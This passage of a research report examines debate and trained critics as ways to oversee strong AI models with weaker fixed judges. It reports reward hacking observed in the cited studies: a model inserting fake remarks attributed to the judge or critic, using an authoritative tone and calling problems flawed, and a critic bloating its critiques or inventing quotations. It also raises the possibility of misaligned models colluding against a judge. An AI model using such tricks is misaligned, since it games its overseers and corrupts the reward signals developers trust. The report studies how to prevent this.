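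Debate clearly beat consultancy for the Gemini pair, the Opus pair and the larger Qwen pair. It made no significant difference for the smallest Qwen judge on either task, or for gpt-oss on code. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than when it read the answer alone.

For Lee's arrangement, the consultancy scores in mathematics are the most worrying. Each of the three judges did worse after reading the strong model's defence of its answer than after seeing the answer alone. Nobody had trained the strong models to persuade the judge. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the longer defence often led judges to agree with wrong answers.

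#### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a capability threshold that depends on the type of task. The number of problems a judge can solve evidently doesn't determine whether it is above the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and gained a lot from the critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the coding problems and gained nothing. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it is more evidence that judging and solving are separate skills.

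Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a critic to help a fixed judge. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In a sample of correct verdicts, the three successful judges had checked the answer themselves 78% to 100% of the time. On code, gpt-oss-20B did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one.

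Where debate worked, it reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right answers it rejected. In the earlier notation, *f* fell and *t* stayed about the same, which is what a developer wants from a source of reward. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of this benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing.

But even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. In the updated post, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that difference is probably because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging was rubber-stamping. The judge may have gained accuracy mainly by trusting a second strong model, which is a poor substitute for oversight if that model can't be trusted either.

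A commenter objected that the setup was closer to a more elaborate grader than to a debate, because the critic was free to agree. The researchers accepted that their debates were not adversarial. The study also covers only five pairs of models, and the critic models had no incentive to deceive the judge.

### Training on the verdict of a debate

Training gives them that incentive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear success at training debaters. The judge became more accurate, but the experiment assigned each debater an answer to defend, so it couldn't show whether a strong model would learn to give better answers.

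Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The strong model was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a fixed copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the AIME mathematics competition. The researchers had the answers but used them only to measure progress.

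In the baseline, the strong model, called Alice, wrote a solution, and the judge read it and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. Except for who acts, this is the setup this report examines, because Alice's reward depended on convincing a weaker model that did not change.

In the debate version, a critic called Bob read Alice's solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If Alice's reward was r, Bob's was 1 − r. The strong model played both roles with the same weights, so it learned to solve problems and to attack solutions at the same time.

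| Model and source of reward | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Strong model trained to convince the judge | 72.6% at its peak |
| Strong model trained through debate | 74.7% at its peak |
| Strong model trained on the known answers | 77.3% at its peak |

The strong model started out slightly less accurate than the judge. After training only to convince the judge, it led the judge by about 6 points, a little over half the lead that training on the known answers produced. This is amplification from a fixed weaker judge, and it contradicts the strongest reading of the commenter's objection.

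In the baseline, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and a developer would have needed the correct answers to know when to stop training. With debate, accuracy took longer to peak but then stayed there. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the 2-point difference between the peaks, which closed 45% of the gap to training on known answers. That seems right, particularly because the calculation behind the 2 points treats several attempts at one question as independent, which overstates how certain the difference is.

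#### How Alice fooled the judge

Alice's main trick in the baseline was to add remarks that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

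When the researchers trained Alice on only a fifth of the problems, her mathematical skills generalised less well to new problems, but her ability to convince the judge declined much less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same for every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the generalisation that could extend a fixed judge's usefulness helps persuasion more than correctness.

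Bob's presence largely stopped these tricks, though Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. The researchers had told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, because conceding earned him less reward.

Bob could also fool the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques, won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers prevented this by limiting him to 150 words. They think a debate without such restrictions will usually end in someone hacking the judge. However, some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

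#### Truths the judge would not accept

To test completeness, the researchers also trained Bob against a fixed Alice, this time using the known answers. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too unlikely to change its initial assessment.

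A fixed judge can limit training even when the strong model has the correct answer and argues for it honestly. A judge that often rejects good arguments has low completeness, which won't rise much if the strong model becomes more honest.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice then learned to fool it much faster. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice answer Bob helped more, bringing accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they only showed arguments to judges, whereas these rebuttals affected what Alice learned. The debates themselves were poor, with Bob inventing quotations from Alice's solution and Alice replying with accusations in capital letters.

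In their post about the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry less about Bob's dishonesty in itself than about the word limit, which may also suppress valid criticism. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues his side whatever the facts, and they plan to keep only Alice's first answer once training ends. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win. Two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so debate suits training that starts before misalignment develops.

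### Must the critic keep learning?

If the critic never changes, the judge and critic together amount to a larger fixed judge, and a strong model can learn what gets past both. If the critic trains too, the reward changes even though the judge's weights don't, because a trick earns less once the critic has learned to point it out.

Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs fit this explanation, because debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest more broadly that any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will have flaws that strong optimisation exploits unless something in the training process prevents it. If so, a developer who keeps the judge fixed has to let something else that determines the reward change during training.

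Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, got a different result without training any model. It generated 50 solutions to each problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and measured how accuracy changed as it selected more strongly for solutions that a weaker judge scored highly. With the judge alone, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate on a set of coding problems, even when it was equivalent to picking the highest-scored of only 10 or 20 solutions. Adding a critic prevented this drop in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no clear difference.

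These findings may be compatible. Picking the best of 20 existing solutions can reveal a judge's weakness, but the model doesn't learn from the selection, so it can't develop a trick that works on every problem. An ordinary critic may be enough for this kind of selection but fail over thousands of training steps. Arcadia's main experiments also covered only 28 questions, and the group says it can't rule out a small benefit from optimising the critic.

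#### Critics that have to prove their point

Another way to stop a critic from bluffing is to check its objection instead of asking a judge whether it sounds convincing. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator together with a critic that names the one flaw it rates most likely, such as a wrong birth date in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An external validator then checks for that flaw. If the flaw is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

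The method relies on a simple equivalence. Let R(a, c) be 1 if output a meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

a meets every requirement exactly when the smallest R(a, c), over all requirements c, is 1

If a critic always found the worst requirement, there would therefore be no need to check the others. Real critics miss some flaws, but they improve with training.

On eight-sentence biographies by a model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks. Training on the scores of a fixed reward model reached only 72.3%, and on four-sentence biographies it lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 65.4%. Wu and colleagues also found that critics worked better when their training continued than when they were fixed, which agrees with the DeepMind result.

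The validator for biographies compared claims with Wikipedia, and the one for code could run a test. This requires much less than a complete answer key, because the developer needs the truth about only one point at a time. A company could use the method for many faults in a proposed code change, such as a crash on an empty file. But if a critic objects that a research plan rests on a doubtful assumption, often no test can settle it in time. A judge then has to decide whether the objection is valid, and the critic can again gain by sounding convincing.
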